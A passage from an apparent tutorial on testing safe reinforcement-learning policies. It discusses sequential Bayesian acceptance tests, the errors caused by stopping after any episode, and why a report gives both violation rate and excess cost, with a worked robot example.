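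An earlier paper, *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021), updates its estimate of the violation rate after every test episode. It starts by treating every rate as equally likely. After s compliant episodes and v violations, the probability that an episode complies has a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution. The procedure accepts the policy once the violation rate is at least 98% likely to be acceptable, and rejects it once the rate is at least 98% likely to be unacceptable. If up to 15% of episodes may violate the limit, the procedure accepts a policy whose first 24 test episodes all comply.

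They tried this on two small tasks, checking the current policy every 1,000 training episodes. In the first, an agent follows a moving particle and must avoid colliding with it too often in at least 85% of episodes. Confidence in the policies rose during training, but some later policies still violated the requirement. In the second, an agent has to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle, and its policies easily met a 90% requirement. Each check stopped after 1,000 episodes even if it hadn't reached a decision. For the first task, which allows violations in up to 15% of episodes, a check would still be undecided at that point if the measured violation rate was between about 13% and 17%.

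The training algorithm also keeps a running confidence, but Belzner and Wirsing warn against taking it at face value because it combines episodes from many policies. On the obstacle task, it was too low at first because it still included the failures of earlier policies. The checks of a frozen policy don't have this problem.

The procedure can also misjudge policies because it can stop after any episode. On the obstacle task, a violation in the first episode leaves a 1% probability that the policy complies, so the procedure rejects it. A policy with a true violation rate of 5% is well within the 10% limit but has a 5% chance of being rejected this way, which is more than the intended error of 2%. A policy that exceeds the limit gets another chance to pass after each episode. Fixing the number of episodes before the test avoids both problems.

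### What to report

Average cost and violation rate can rank two policies differently, and neither measures how bad the violations are. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compared two methods for adapting to new tasks, Safe AD and A-Lag. A-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier that changes between test episodes. It had the lower average cost on both of these speed-limit tasks:

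| Task | Method | Violation rate | Excess per violating episode | Excess averaged over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 12.3% | 20 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 15.8% | 13 | 2.0 |
| Ant | Safe AD | 35.6% | 6 | 2.2 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 18.4% | 12 | 2.2 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. A-Lag violated the limit half as often on Ant as on HalfCheetah, but by twice as much. Kwon and colleagues conclude that papers should report both the violation rate and the excess.

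The table below lists what a reader needs to judge a tightened policy, with invented values:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Required limit b and acceptable violation rate | 25 hazard steps, 5% |
| Training limit d | 15 |
| Average cost in the final test | 13.8 |
| Violation rate | 11.0% (110 of 1,000 episodes) |
| Average excess per violating episode | 36 steps |
| Return | 17.4 |
| Training runs | 5, with violation rates from 11% to 19% |

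The report should also state whether the test used action noise and which episodes the engineer used to choose the policy.

### A policy that passes on average cost and fails on violations

The policy in the example meets a limit of 25 on average cost. With a standard deviation of 21 over 1,000 episodes, even the cautious Bernstein margin of about 10.4 puts the upper bound on average cost at 24.2. But the requirement allows violations in only 5% of episodes. Because the engineer may have to retrain and test again, the policy must have at most 36 violations to pass this first test, and 63 are enough to show that the rate is too high. The policy had 110, so the true rate is at least 9.4% with 95% confidence, and the engineer should reject the policy rather than extend the test.

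The size of the excess in the violating episodes is a reason not to lower d again. These episodes have an average cost of 61, and the others average about 8, so violating episodes contribute 6.7 to the overall average of 13.8 and compliant ones contribute 7.1. If the robot stopped making brief, harmless hazard crossings altogether, its average cost would fall to 6.7. It would then meet a training limit of 7 while still violating in 11% of episodes.

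The engineer should instead watch some of the 110 episodes to see where the robot gets stuck, then retrain with a constraint on the average excess over 25. The robot can lower that average only by making the bad episodes rarer or shorter. If the violating episodes had averaged 28 instead of 61, it would have made sense to try a slightly lower d first.

After retraining, the engineer selects a policy from the new runs using one set of episodes and tests it on 1,000 other episodes. Because this is the second test, the policy passes only if it has at most 34 violations.
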